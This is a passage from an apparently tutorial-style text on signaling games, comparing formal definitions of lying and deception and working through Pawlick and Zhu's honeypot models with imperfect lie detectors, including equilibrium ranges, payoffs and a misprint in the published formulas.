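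The proposal is still new and has clear limits. The proof that it yields a single outcome covers games in which all types of sender want the same thing from the receiver, such as a higher wage. Security games often break that condition because the defender wants attackers to avoid its real machines and to attack its honeypots. In other games, two equilibria can each be more persuasive than the other, or three can form a cycle. The paper suggests that the least persuasive equilibrium may then be the reasonable prediction, even though the method was built to find the most persuasive one. The method also can't single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model.

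Wolitzky describes approaches that change the game so that fewer equilibria survive. One adds noise to the messages the receiver sees, so that no observation is impossible. Another derives the meaning of rare messages from players' learning by experience. A third, due to Tommaso Denti, assumes that observing the message takes effort. In the quiche equilibrium, the bully has to keep watching for beer that nobody drinks. If watching takes any effort, the bully stops, the threat of a duel disappears, and surly types go back to beer. When watching takes little effort, the surly type always drinks beer and the wimp eats quiche just often enough to make watching worthwhile. As the effort shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the equilibrium in which both drink beer.

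This last approach is probably the most useful of the three for a security model, because monitoring costs money. If an equilibrium relies on a defender forever checking for something that never happens, the modeller should ask whether the defender would keep paying for those checks.

### Common mistakes and software

The most common omission in describing an equilibrium is what the receiver would believe after a message that no one sends. For example, "both types drink beer and there is no duel" is incomplete, because the wimp would switch to quiche if the bully also left quiche eaters alone. A full description adds that the bully would duel a quiche eater, because he believes a quiche eater is at least 50% likely to be a wimp.

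A related error is to check deviations for only one type. When honeypots are plentiful and the attacker withdraws from everything, the defender has no reason to deviate with a real machine, but it could gain by deviating with a honeypot, which earns nothing unless someone attacks it. A modeller who checked only the real machines would miss the restriction on beliefs that this equilibrium needs.

People often mistakenly work out a player's mixed strategy from that player's own payoffs. In the certificate example, this would lead them to predict that a higher cost of forgery reduces forgeries, when in equilibrium it increases trust instead. They can also easily confuse the share of one type with the share of the other. Pawlick and Zhu do this once, writing that the defender wants close to 40% of its systems to be normal when the figure from their own analysis is close to 60%.

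Pawlick and Zhu used Gambit, a free program that computes equilibria of finite games. The user draws the game tree, enters the payoffs, and groups together the points that the receiver can't tell apart. If the user forgets the grouping, the receiver knows the sender's type, and the program solves a different game without reporting an error. In the honeypot game, the sign of this mistake would be an attacker who never attacks a honeypot.

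Gambit works with numbers, so one run covers one set of payoffs and one prior. Finding the threshold of 15/37 takes either algebra or many runs. Many of its methods compute Nash equilibria, which may rest on threats that the receiver would not carry out. The user therefore has to check the response to every unsent message by hand.

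## Deciding whether a message is a lie, a deception or neither

In the equilibria above, the receiver knows the sender's strategy and updates correctly, so the sender may not be deceiving anyone. An attacker who knows that the defender calls every machine "real" learns nothing from the word and does not form a false belief because of it. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition, and economists and philosophers have proposed several conflicting definitions.

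### Why correct updating is right on average

In the first example, 940 users said "benign", 240 of them malicious, and 60 said "malicious", all of them truthfully. The receiver's probability of malice was therefore about 26% after "benign" and 100% after "malicious". Weighted by the number of users who sent each message, these average to the prior of 30%. Posteriors average to the prior in this way in every signaling game, because the probability of a message times the posterior probability of a type after it is the probability that the type and the message occur together, and adding this up over all messages gives the prior probability of the type.

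A stronger result is that each type, on average, moves the receiver towards the truth, because it tends to send the messages that are evidence for it. Averaged over the 300 malicious users, the receiver's probability of malice is (240 × 26% + 60 × 100%) ÷ 300, or about 40%, which is higher than the prior of 30%. But 240 of the 300 lower that probability to 26%, so any deception in equilibrium must be in individual messages like theirs.

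All this assumes that the receiver knows the sender's strategy. Suppose the receiver thinks that only 20% of malicious users say "benign", when 80% do. It then assigns an 8% probability of malice to each of the 940 users who say "benign", and its average over all users falls to 13%, so it is wrong on average. Some economists reserve the word "deception" for such mistakes, which by definition cannot occur in equilibrium.

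### Lies depend on words, deception on beliefs

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives definitions under which a sender can deceive even a receiver who understands the sender's strategy perfectly.

Whether a message is a lie depends only on its literal meaning and the sender's type, not on the sender's intentions or the receiver's reaction. Each meaningful message places the sender's type in some set, such as "good or outstanding". The message is true if the type is in the set and a lie if it isn't. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the sender's type. Many philosophers would also require an intention to deceive, but Sobel cites a study by Coleman and Kay in which people judged eight stories. Whether the speaker believed a statement to be false mattered most in whether people called it a lie.

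Whether a message is deceptive depends on the beliefs it produces. With two types, a message is deceptive if some other available message would have led the receiver to assign a higher probability to the true type. With more types, a message is deceptive if, compared with some other available message, it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true type without lowering any other type's probability by a larger proportion.

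Letters of recommendation illustrate the difference between lying and deceiving. Suppose that referees always exaggerate by one step, calling average students "good", good ones "outstanding" and outstanding ones "the best in years". Readers who know the custom work out each student's true quality, so the letters don't deceive them even though every letter is a lie. If one referee ignores the custom and truthfully calls a good student "good", readers conclude that the student is average, so a true statement deceives them. Senders may prefer to deceive without lying. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth.

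Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, and not with the prior. If the receiver would believe the same thing after every message, the sender cannot deceive. This seems right, but it makes the verdict depend on off-path beliefs. Suppose that half the machines in the honeypot game are honeypots and the defender calls them all "real". The attacker gives each a 50% chance of being a honeypot. The equilibrium allows any belief of at least 15/37, or about 41%, after the unused word "honeypot", and the choice determines which labels are deceptive:

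| Attacker's probability of a honeypot after the word "honeypot" | Labels that are deceptive |
|---|---|
| 80% | "Real" on a honeypot |
| 50% | None |
| 45% | "Real" on a real machine |

In the last row, the attacker gives a real machine a 50% chance of being real, but would have given it 55% if the defender had called it a honeypot. All three rows describe the same observable behaviour, and the honeypots' labels are lies in all three.

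Deception in this sense need not hurt the receiver. Suppose the sender's type is A, and one message would leave the receiver with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for types A, B and C, while another would leave it with 40%, 40% and 20%. The second message is deceptive. Suppose also that the receiver gains 1 by acting when the type is A or B and loses 3.5 by acting when it is C. The expected payoff from acting is −0.125 after the first message and 0.1 after the second, so the receiver would act only after the second. Since the type is A, the deceptive message leads to the better decision. Sobel therefore uses a separate term, "damaging", for a message that leads the receiver to a worse decision than another message would have. The US Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception is closer to Sobel's "damaging", since it requires a material effect on the consumer. With only two types,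 a deceptive message never leads a receiver who responds optimally to a better decision.

### Deception without intentions

Biologists need a definition that covers animals, which may have no intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed an account for such cases in *Signals* (2008). He starts from signals with no intrinsic meaning and measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities.

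In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis quote Skyrms's 2010 definition of deception. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures the sender's gain and the receiver's loss against what each would get if the receiver knew the truth.

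Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea that a deceptive signal misleads and benefits its sender, but reject how Skyrms defines both misleading and benefit. They object to his definition of misleading with the example of a ball hidden under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so the probabilities go from one third each to one half, one half and zero. You have learned something, yet the probability of one false location has risen, so Skyrms's definition implies that the empty cup misled you. They propose instead that a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. This is easy to check with two states, but with three or more there are competing measures of accuracy, though they often agree.

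The correction has the awkward consequence that a predatory firefly's flash may not be misleading. Suppose that a male has a 2% chance of being near a mate, a 1% chance of being near a predator and a 97% chance of being near neither, and that mates and predators both flash. A predator's flash then raises the probability of the truth, that a predator is near, from 1% to 33%. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is no longer deceptive once males have adapted to it, though it was deceptive when the mimicry was new. A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, describes that earlier stage, in which a male who sees the first mutant predator's flash lowers the probability of a predator to zero.

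Their second objection concerns the sender's benefit. In one of their games, females of an imaginary species are terrestrial or amphibious with equal probability, and a male chooses where to meet them. The female's payoff comes first:

| Female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" 3/4 of the time and otherwise give a vague signal. Amphibious females signal "terrestrial" and "amphibious" 3/8 of the time each, and give the vague signal the remaining 1/4 of the time. The male's best responses are land after "terrestrial", water after "amphibious" and the beach after the vague signal.

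An amphibious female who signals "terrestrial" lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 50% to 33%. She gets 4 instead of the 0 she would get if the male knew her type, and he gets 0 instead of 10, so her signal meets Skyrms's definition of deception. But the vague signal would have earned her 12, and the false signal earns less than her average of 4.5 over the three signals, so evolution would make it rarer. Fallis and Lewis argue that the male may have been misled by accident, and that a signal is deceptive only if the sender's benefit explains why it persists. They also drop the requirement that the receiver lose, since people tell white lies for the listener's good.

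### Two rival definitions

Peter Godfrey-Smith, in a review of Skyrms's book, proposed judging a use of a signal by what would happen if it became more common. Honest uses keep the system going, while deceptive ones would eventually make receivers stop responding as they do. McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) defines deception relative to the population. As Fallis and Lewis explain it, an individual deceives by profitably using a signal differently from the average sender, so that receivers underestimate the probability of the true state and overestimate that of a false one.

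Fallis and Lewis test both proposals on a game with a third, purely aquatic type, in which all three types are equally common. The male gets 8 for meeting a terrestrial or amphibious female on the beach, and 10 for meeting a terrestrial female on land or an amphibious female in the water. Terrestrial and amphibious females both get their highest payoff on the beach. Each signals her own type 7/9 of the time and the other's 2/9 of the time, while aquatic females are honest. After "terrestrial", the male expects 7.8 on land and 8 on the beach, so he chooses the beach. He does the same after "amphibious". No female can do better by changing her signals, so this is an equilibrium. An amphibious female who signals "terrestrial" lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 33% to 22%, which Fallis and Lewis count as deception.

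Godfrey-Smith's test gives the opposite answer. If amphibious females always signalled "terrestrial", the male would still choose the beach, so the false signal does not undermine anything. But if they signalled "amphibious" more than 8/9 of the time, he would switch to water, so the honest signal does. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015) also argues against Godfrey-Smith, using games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information.

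The same equilibrium is a problem for McWhirter's definition of deception. If every female mixes signals in the same way, none departs from the average, so there is no misuse and no deception. Yet *Deception and Formal Models of Communication* concludes that the definition allows universal deception in equilibrium. The two claims may be compatible, because the same mixture of signals can come from females who each follow a fixed rule. A female who always signals "terrestrial", whether she is terrestrial or amphibious, does depart from the average. The male sees the same signals in the same proportions in either population, so McWhirter's verdict depends on something the male cannot observe.

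*Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) keeps the intuitive verdict on the fireflies by taking a signal's meaning from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. The flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female" because that is what it conveys between mates, so a predator's flash is false however well males have adapted to it. This gives animals without a language something like Sobel's lie. The account does not answer the objection that the flash makes the male's beliefs more accurate, and it assigns no meaning to a signal that is never used between parties with common interests. It works well enough for honeypots, since administrators also describe machines to colleagues who need the truth.

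### A model that penalises lies and deception separately

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, put the distinction into the sender's payoff. A sender knows something about a quantity, such as a job applicant's ability, and wants the receiver's estimate of it to be high. The available language is imperfect. Grades and degrees, for example, reflect ability plus some noise, which the sender can also see. The sender chooses a number to report and pays two penalties:

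- a lying cost, (c/2) × (report − what the language prescribes)²
- a deception cost, (e/2) × (receiver's estimate − sender's own estimate)²

Suppose that the sender knows the quantity exactly, and that the quantity and the noise each have a variance of 1 and the noise averages zero. The formulas then give:

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Share of the noise passed on | Average exaggeration | Variance left for the receiver |
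|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 90% | 0.14 | 0.41 |

With no deception cost, a higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but doesn't make the receiver better informed. The receiver's estimates must be right on average, so it already knows the average exaggeration and subtracts it. A deception cost gives the sender a reason to remove the noise from the report. Removing it requires departing from what the language prescribes, and a higher lying cost discourages this, leaving the receiver worse informed.

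As the penalty for lying approaches zero with the penalty for deception fixed, the report becomes fully informative, but the exaggeration and the sender's expected penalties grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that combining heavy penalties for deception with moderate ones for lying avoids this. A penalty aimed at reports that are both untrue and deceptive can bring the sender's expected penalties close to zero. These results cover only equilibria in which reports and estimates are linear, and they assume that someone can measure the gap between the two parties' estimates, which is much harder than checking a statement against a record.

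Although Bertomeu and Cheynel build on Sobel, they measure deception differently. When messages carry no information, Sobel finds no deception, because no other message would have helped the receiver. Bertomeu and Cheynel's deception cost is highest in that case, because the receiver's estimate is as far as possible from the sender's.

### A test for a model of deception

A modeller should first identify what the model measures. It measures lies if it compares messages with types, deception if it compares the receiver's posterior beliefs, and damage if it compares the receiver's payoffs.

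The next step is to check whether messages have a fixed meaning, since in cheap talk they need not. Sobel shows that swapping the words in an equilibrium, along with the receiver's responses to them, gives another equilibrium with the same actions and payoffs. The swap turns a sender who always tells the truth into one who always lies, yet the receiver is just as well informed. The frequency of lies in such a model therefore means little unless something outside it fixes the language, such as a detector that compares the message with the type or a penalty for false statements.

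The last step is to check whether the conclusion holds under another definition. Skyrms claimed to have refuted Kant's view that universal deception is impossible, but Fallis and Lewis reply that the signals in his example only rule out false possibilities and so mislead nobody. They make the same objection to Bruner's *Disclosure and Information Transfer in Signaling Games* (2015), which argues that deception can occur in equilibrium even when signals cannot be faked.

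The game with two types of female shows how much can change. If the vague signal means "terrestrial or amphibious", the definitions classify an amphibious female's signals as follows:

| Signal | Lie | Deceptive for Sobel | Deceptive for Skyrms | Deceptive for Godfrey-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrestrial" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Amphibious" | No | No | No | No |
| Vague | No | Yes | No | Yes |

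The vague signal leaves the male's belief at the prior, so Skyrms does not count it as deception. Sobel does, because "amphibious" would have revealed the truth. Godfrey-Smith does too, because the male would switch to water if amphibious females sent the vague signal much more often. An amphibious female therefore deceives 37.5% of the time under Skyrms's definition and 62.5% under the other two, though the male's choices and both players' payoffs are the same under all three.

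## Adding a detector that gives probabilistic alerts

Without a detector, a defender who describes every machine as "real" does exactly as well as one who describes every machine as "honeypot". A detector that reacts to lies changes this, because the consequences of a message now depend on whether it is true. Pawlick and colleagues call a cheap-talk game with such a detector a signaling game with evidence.

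In their version of the honeypot example, the message is how busy a machine looks. Machines that people use are normally active, and honeypots are normally inactive because nobody has a reason to use them. The defender can make a honeypot look active by sending it traffic or simulating mouse movements, and can make a real machine look inactive by restricting what its users do. The notation is:

| | 0 | 1 |
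|---|---|---|
| Type θ | Real machine | Honeypot |
| Message m | Looks active | Looks inactive |
| Detector's output e | No alert | Alert |
| Attacker's action a | Attack | Withdraw |

A message is honest if m = θ and a lie if m ≠ θ. The attacker guesses right if a = θ.

### Five assumptions about payoffs

Pawlick and colleagues assume that:

1. The message has no direct effect on either player's payoff.
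2. When θ = 0, the receiver prefers a = 0.
3. When θ = 1, the receiver prefers a = 1.
4. When θ = 0, the sender prefers a = 1.
5. When θ = 1, the sender prefers a = 0.

The receiver wants to guess the sender's type correctly, and the sender wants the receiver to guess wrong. The payoffs in the earlier honeypot game fit this description. Guessing right is worth Δ0 = 15 to the attacker when the machine is real and Δ1 = 22 when it is a honeypot. The first assumption requires disguises to cost almost nothing, which Pawlick and colleagues think is reasonable for programs that a defender writes once and uses many times.

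The last two assumptions are restrictive because they require both types of sender to want to fool the receiver. Pawlick and colleagues give the phishing filter in an email program as an example of a detector, but email does not satisfy the assumptions, since legitimate correspondents want their readers to believe them. The earlier example of malicious and benign users does not satisfy them either, because a benign user wants the receiver to recognise it as benign. Whether both types want to fool the receiver matters a good deal to the results, as the analysis of pooling below will show.

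### What the detector responds to

The detector, with its true-positive rate β and false-positive rate α, acts between the sender's move and the receiver's. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a second move by chance, with probabilities that neither player can control. Both players know α and β, so the model assumes that the defender knows how well the attacker's tools work. It also assumes that β is at least as large as α. This loses no generality, because if alerts were more common after honest messages, the receiver could treat an alert as a sign of honesty.

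Pawlick and colleagues interpret the detector in two ways. It can be a tool that the receiver uses, like the programs attackers use to look for virtual machines, which often host honeypots. Or it can represent the sender's own tendency to leak cues. For example, lying takes mental effort, which sometimes shows, and fake product reviews tend to lack concrete and spatial detail. The two interpretations are compatible, since a tool needs cues to work with, and the mathematics is the same for both. But they suggest different ways α and β might change over time, since a receiver can buy a better tool and a sender can learn to leak fewer cues.

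A modeller also has to check whether the detector responds to the lie or to the sender's type. Pawlick and Zhu (2015) illustrate α and β with a timing test that runs instructions known to take longer on a virtual machine than on a physical one. This test responds to the machine's type, whether or not the defender has disguised it. Suppose that 90% of honeypots and 30% of real machines give a slow result. Among machines that look active, a slow result suggests a lie, so the detector has β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. Among machines that look inactive, a fast result suggests a lie, and it occurs for 70% of disguised real machines and 10% of undisguised honeypots, so the same test has β = 0.7 and α = 0.1.

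The model allows only one pair of rates for both messages, and a test of the sender's type can meet that condition only if α + β = 1. The detector in the 2018 case study fits better because it looks for signs of the disguise itself, such as traffic that all comes from one automated source, desktop icons that nobody clicks, or artificial limits on what users do. Assuming that the attacker is equally good at spotting both disguises is still a simplification.

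### Random and perfect detectors

If α = β, an alert is equally likely after a lie and after an honest message, so it gives the receiver no information. The game reduces to cheap talk, and a 41% share of honeypots is again enough to deter every attack.

If β = 1 and α = 0, the detector gives an alert after every lie and at no other time, so the attacker can work out the type of every machine. For example, an active machine is real if there is no alert and a honeypot if there is one. Pawlick and Zhu showed in 2015 that any strategy for the defender is then part of an equilibrium, because no message can hide a machine's type. With 28% honeypots, the attacker gets an average of 10.80 per machine and the defender gets −7.20. The defender can still lie, but gains nothing by it. Pawlick and colleagues compare this extreme to games of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender may stay silent but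 cannot lie.

No separating equilibrium exists with any detector between these extremes. If the defender always told the truth, the attacker would know that every alert was a false positive and would ignore it, so a lie would always deceive the attacker. If the defender always lied, the attacker would believe the opposite of every message, so the defender could always deceive the attacker by telling the truth.

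### Four borders and five ranges

To look for pooling equilibria, suppose that the defender makes all its machines look the same. The attacker then learns only from the detector. Let p be the share of honeypots, and define

r = Δ1·p ÷ (Δ0·(1 − p))

The ratio r is the attacker's expected loss on honeypots divided by its expected gain on real machines if it attacked everything. With no further information, the attacker withdraws when r is above 1. When it sees the detector's output, it multiplies r by the probability of that output for a honeypot divided by the probability for a real machine, and withdraws if the product is above 1.

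With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the four possible observations have these effects:

| All machines look | Detector | r is multiplied by | Attacker withdraws if the share of honeypots is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No alert | (1 − α)/(1 − β) = 7 | 9% |
| Active | Alert | β/α = 3 | 19% |
| Inactive | Alert | α/β = 1/3 | 67% |
| Active | No alert | (1 − β)/(1 − α) = 1/7 | 83% |

An alert on an inactive machine lowers the chance of a honeypot because it suggests that the inactivity is a disguise. The last column comes from setting the product to 1 and solving for r. If the solution is r = t, the border is at p = tΔ0 ÷ (tΔ0 + Δ1). Pawlick (2018) writes the four borders in this form in *Game Theory for Cyber Deception*. For an alert on an active machine, t is 1/3 and the border is 5 ÷ 27, or 18.5%.

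Suppose that 10% of the machines are honeypots and they all look active. An alert triples the odds that a machine is a honeypot from 1:9 to 1:3, so the probability rises to 25%. The attacker withdraws only above 41%, so it still attacks. The detector catches 90% of disguised honeypots, but honeypots are so rare that three in four alerts are false positives.

If the same machines all looked inactive, the attacker would act on the detector's output. Silence would multiply the odds of a honeypot by 7, raising the probability from 10% to 44%, which is enough to make the attacker withdraw.

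This difference decides which message the machines can share. Pooling on a message is an equilibrium if the attacker would do the same thing with or without an alert, and it fails if the attacker would follow the detector. The five ranges are therefore:

| Share of honeypots | How machines look in equilibrium | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All active, or all inactive | Attacks everything |
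| 9% to 19% | All active | Attacks everything |
| 19% to 67% | Both types mix | Depends on the message and the alert |
| 67% to 83% | All inactive | Withdraws from everything |
| Above 83% | All active, or all inactive | Withdraws from everything |

In the second and fourth ranges, the common type tells the truth and the rare type lies. Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security*, call this "majority reveal".

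As in any pooling equilibrium, the attacker needs a belief about the message that nobody sends. Suppose 10% of machines are honeypots and every machine looks active. The equilibrium holds only if the attacker would attack an unexpectedly inactive machine even when the detector stays silent. Silence multiplies the odds of a honeypot by 7, so before checking the detector, the attacker must believe that the chance of a honeypot is at most 9%, slightly below the network average. This belief is easy to defend because the attacker already attacks every honeypot. The defender could therefore gain from an unexpected message only if the machine is real, and under the intuitive criterion the attacker should conclude that it is.

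A conservative detector, for which α + β is below 1, reverses the messages in the second and fourth ranges. With β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, for example, the borders are at the same four shares, but the network with 10% honeypots must make everything look inactive. When honeypots are scarce, the defender has to choose an appearance for which no detector output would raise suspicion enough to change the attacker's decision. An aggressive detector seldom misses a lie, so silence about a machine that looks inactive is strong evidence of a honeypot. With a conservative detector, the strong evidence is an alert on a machine that looks active, because false alerts are rare.

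Pawlick and colleagues describe the equilibrium in the second and fourth ranges as unique, but only the attacks and payoffs are unique, and the messages can vary. For example, with 900 real machines and 100 honeypots, all the honeypots and half the real machines might look active, while the other real machines look inactive. The detector gives an alert for 135 active real machines and 90 active honeypots, so an active machine that triggers an alert has a 40.0% chance of being a honeypot, just below the 40.5% at which the attacker would withdraw. An inactive machine is certainly real. The attacker therefore attacks every machine, and no machine can gain by changing how it looks, so this is also an equilibrium. However, the share of honest messages is 45% here and 90% when everything looks active. Predicting how often senders lie in these ranges therefore requires a reason to prefer one of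 these equilibria over the other.

### Why pooling fails in the middle range

In the middle range, the attacker bases its decision on the detector, whichever appearance the machines share. Suppose 28% of the machines are honeypots and all of them look active. An alert raises the probability that a machine is a honeypot to 54%, so the attacker withdraws. Without an alert, it attacks. A real machine is not disguised, so it escapes attack only when the detector gives a false alert, which happens 30% of the time. A disguised honeypot is attacked only when the detector misses it, which happens 10% of the time.

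Whether a machine gains by looking inactive instead depends on how the attacker would respond:

| Attacker's response to an inactive machine | Chance that a real machine escapes if it switches (30% if it stays) | Chance that a honeypot draws an attack if it switches (10% if it stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Always attack | 0% | 100% |
| Always withdraw | 100% | 0% |
| Withdraw unless there is an alert | 10% | 30% |
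| Attack unless there is an alert | 90% | 70% |

Under every response without randomization, at least one type gains by switching, so no belief about inactive machines can sustain the equilibrium. Pawlick and colleagues check only these responses, but randomizing does not help. To keep honeypots from switching, the attacker would have to attack at most 10% of inactive honeypots. Even if it withdrew whenever there was no alert, it would also have to withdraw after at least two thirds of the alerts, and a real machine that switched would then avoid attack at least 70% of the time.

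The third row shows the most natural response, in which the attacker believes a message unless there is an alert. The honeypot then gains by telling the truth, because the attacker is more likely to disbelieve an honest message (30%) than to miss a lie (10%). The same is true of any aggressive detector, defined as one with α above 1 − β. With a conservative detector, a lie is more likely to go undetected than an honest message is to cause a false alert, so the honest type switches to lying. If α + β = 1, neither type gains by switching, and pooling remains an equilibrium in the middle range.

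Pawlick and Zhu first found the gap by computer in 2015. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.5, they found equilibria without randomization when 10% or 80% of the machines were honeypots, but none at 40%. The border formulas explain this, since the middle range for that detector runs from 30% to 52%.

The gap depends on the assumption that both types want to fool the receiver. Suppose again that 30% of users are malicious, and that every user says "benign" and wants to be let in. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, an alert raises the probability of malice to 56%, so the receiver blocks users after an alert and admits them otherwise. Benign users get in 70% of the time and malicious ones 10% of the time. No user gains by saying "malicious" if the receiver blocks anyone who does, so pooling is an equilibrium even though the receiver follows the detector. The five ranges are therefore unsuitable for modelling phishing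 or false logins.

### The mixed equilibrium

If the attacker always followed the detector in the middle range, the defender would do best to be honest about every machine. But if the defender were always honest, the attacker would have no reason to follow the detector. In equilibrium, therefore, the attacker ignores some alerts and the defender lies some of the time.

Let the attacker believe every message that comes without an alert, and disbelieve a message that comes with an alert with probability d. An honest machine fools the attacker only if there is a false alert and the attacker acts on it, which has probability αd. A lying machine fools the attacker unless there is an alert and the attacker acts on it, so its chance is 1 − βd. The machine is indifferent between honesty and lying if these are equal:

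αd = 1 − βd, so d = 1 ÷ (α + β) = 1 ÷ 1.2 = 5/6

When there is an alert, the attacker thus withdraws from an active machine with probability 5/6, but from an inactive machine with probability only 1/6, because an alert on an inactive machine suggests that it is real. An honest machine fools the attacker with probability 0.3 × 5/6 = 25%, and a lying machine with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 25%. This holds for both real machines and honeypots, so neither type has a reason to prefer one message to the other.

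The attacker will randomize after an alert only if the alert leaves it indifferent between attacking and withdrawing. The table of borders has already given the conditions for this. An alert on an active machine leaves the attacker indifferent if 18.5% of the active machines are honeypots, and an alert on an inactive machine does so if 67.2% of the inactive machines are. The defender's lies must therefore sort the network into two groups with exactly these shares of honeypots. If 28% of all machines are honeypots, the inactive group has to contain (28 − 18.5) ÷ (67.2 − 18.5), or 19.5%, of the machines. In a network of 1,000, the full picture is:

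| What the attacker sees | Real machines | Honeypots | Chance of a honeypot | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, no alert | 459 | 15 | 3% | Never |
| Active, alert | 197 | 134 | 41% | 5 times in 6 |
| Inactive, alert | 58 | 39 | 41% | 1 time in 6 |
| Inactive, no alert | 6 | 92 | 93% | Always |

The attacker holds the same belief in the two middle rows but withdraws at very different frequencies. It can do so because it is indifferent about withdrawing in both rows, and each frequency is the one that keeps the defender indifferent.

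Of the 720 real machines, 64 look inactive, which is 9%. Of the 280 honeypots, 131 do, which is 47%. In general, the probabilities of looking inactive are:

- for a real machine, (αβr − α²) ÷ (β² − α²)
- for a honeypot, (β² − αβ/r) ÷ (β² − α²)

As honeypots become more common, both types look inactive more often:

| Share of honeypots | Real machines that look inactive | Honeypots that look inactive | All machines that look inactive |
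|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 28% | 9% | 47% | 19% |
| 40% | 24% | 74% | 44% |
| 50% | 43% | 87% | 65% |
| 60% | 70% | 95% | 85% |

Within the middle range, the active and inactive groups change in size but not in make-up. The inactive group is empty at 19%, and the active group is empty at 67%. The mixed equilibrium therefore joins smoothly with the pooling equilibria on either side. It is also the only equilibrium in the middle range.

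For a conservative detector, the same two formulas apply with 1 − β in place of α and 1 − α in place of β, but they give the probability of looking active. With β = 0.7, α = 0.1 and a 28% share of honeypots, 9% of real machines and 47% of honeypots look active. The attacker then acts on every alert and randomizes when there is none.

### An error in the printed formulas

The formulas that Pawlick and colleagues print for the sender's strategy differ from those above because the detector terms are swapped between their two theorems. The theorem for aggressive detectors has 1 − α where β belongs and 1 − β where α belongs, and the theorem for conservative detectors has the opposite mistake. With 28% honeypots, the printed version for aggressive detectors would make 6% of real machines and 77% of honeypots look inactive. The paper's case study gives 9% and 47%, which also follow from the equations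 in the paper's appendix. Pawlick repeats the mistake, as do Zhang and colleagues.

Anyone copying the formulas, including from the 2019 journal version by Pawlick and colleagues, can check them at the ends of the middle range. For an aggressive detector, both probabilities should be 0 at the lower border and 1 at the upper one, but the misprinted formulas give 0.03 and 0.58 at the lower border. The case study also contains a notation error, where m = 1 once stands for an active machine and a = 1 for an attack.

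### What the detector does to the payoffs

In the middle range, the attacker guesses right about 75% of the machines of each type. The average payoffs per machine compare as follows with those in the game without a detector:

| Share of honeypots | Defender, no detector | Defender, with detector | Attacker, no detector | Attacker, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.50 | −8.50 | 11.30 | 11.30 |
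| 28% | −5.80 | −4.87 | 4.64 | 6.56 |
| 40% | −4.00 | −3.85 | 0.20 | 4.55 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −3.00 | 0 | 2.88 |
| 60% | 0.40 | −2.15 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The detector's largest effect is to raise the share of honeypots needed to deter attacks completely, from 41% to 67%. A defender who kept the share at 41% would go from a small gain to a loss of almost 4 per machine. The optimal network in the earlier game is therefore safe only against an attacker who cannot recognise a disguise at all.

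When 28% of the machines are honeypots, the detector helps both sides. The attacker would otherwise attack every machine, but the detector leads it to withdraw from 75% of the honeypots and, by mistake, from 25% of the real machines. The defender gains 11 for each real machine spared and loses only 5 for each honeypot the attacker avoids. Pawlick and Zhu noted in 2015 that a defender can gain when its attacker learns to detect deception.

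Under the attacker's strategy, a machine fools the attacker equally often whether it lies or not, so the attacker's average payoff stays the same however the defender behaves. Pawlick and colleagues prove this in general. An attacker who follows this strategy needs to know only α and β, not how often each type lies, but gives up the chance to exploit a defender who lies too much or too little.

The defender is not guaranteed its equilibrium payoff if the attacker departs from its equilibrium strategy. In simulations by Pawlick and colleagues, the defender nearly always did better after such a departure. With 28% honeypots, however, an attacker who ignores all alerts, attacking every active machine and sparing every inactive one, still gets 6.56 per machine, while the defender's payoff falls from −4.87 to −5.75. An attacker who wants to do damage can therefore do more of it without lowering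 its own payoff.

All this supposes that the defender can make a real machine look inactive, and Xu and colleagues reject this kind of assumption. If real machines always look active, an inactive machine must be a honeypot, so every honeypot will pose as active. With 28% honeypots, the attacker then attacks unless there is an alert, and neither player needs to randomize. The defender gets −4.68 per machine, slightly more than in the mixed equilibrium, because 30% of the real machines now escape attack instead of 25%. However, complete deterrence now takes 83% honeypots instead of 67%, because the defender can no longer hide real machines among inactive ones.

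## Choosing the detector's error rates

The attacker's detector has so far had fixed error rates, usually β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. The builder of a detector has some choice over these rates, because most detectors measure a continuous quantity and give an alert when it crosses a threshold.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Pawlick and Zhu's example is a timing test from Jason Franklin and colleagues that measures how long a machine takes to run a loop of instructions. Network delays add noise to the measurements, so some physical machines look slow and some virtual ones look fast. Among machines that the defender describes as real, α is the share of real machines whose times are above the threshold, and β is the share of honeypots whose times are above it.

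Pawlick and colleagues summarise a detector with two other numbers:

- quality, J = β − α, which is 0 for a random detector and 1 for a perfect one
- aggressiveness, G = α + β − 1, which is positive for an aggressive detector and negative for a conservative one

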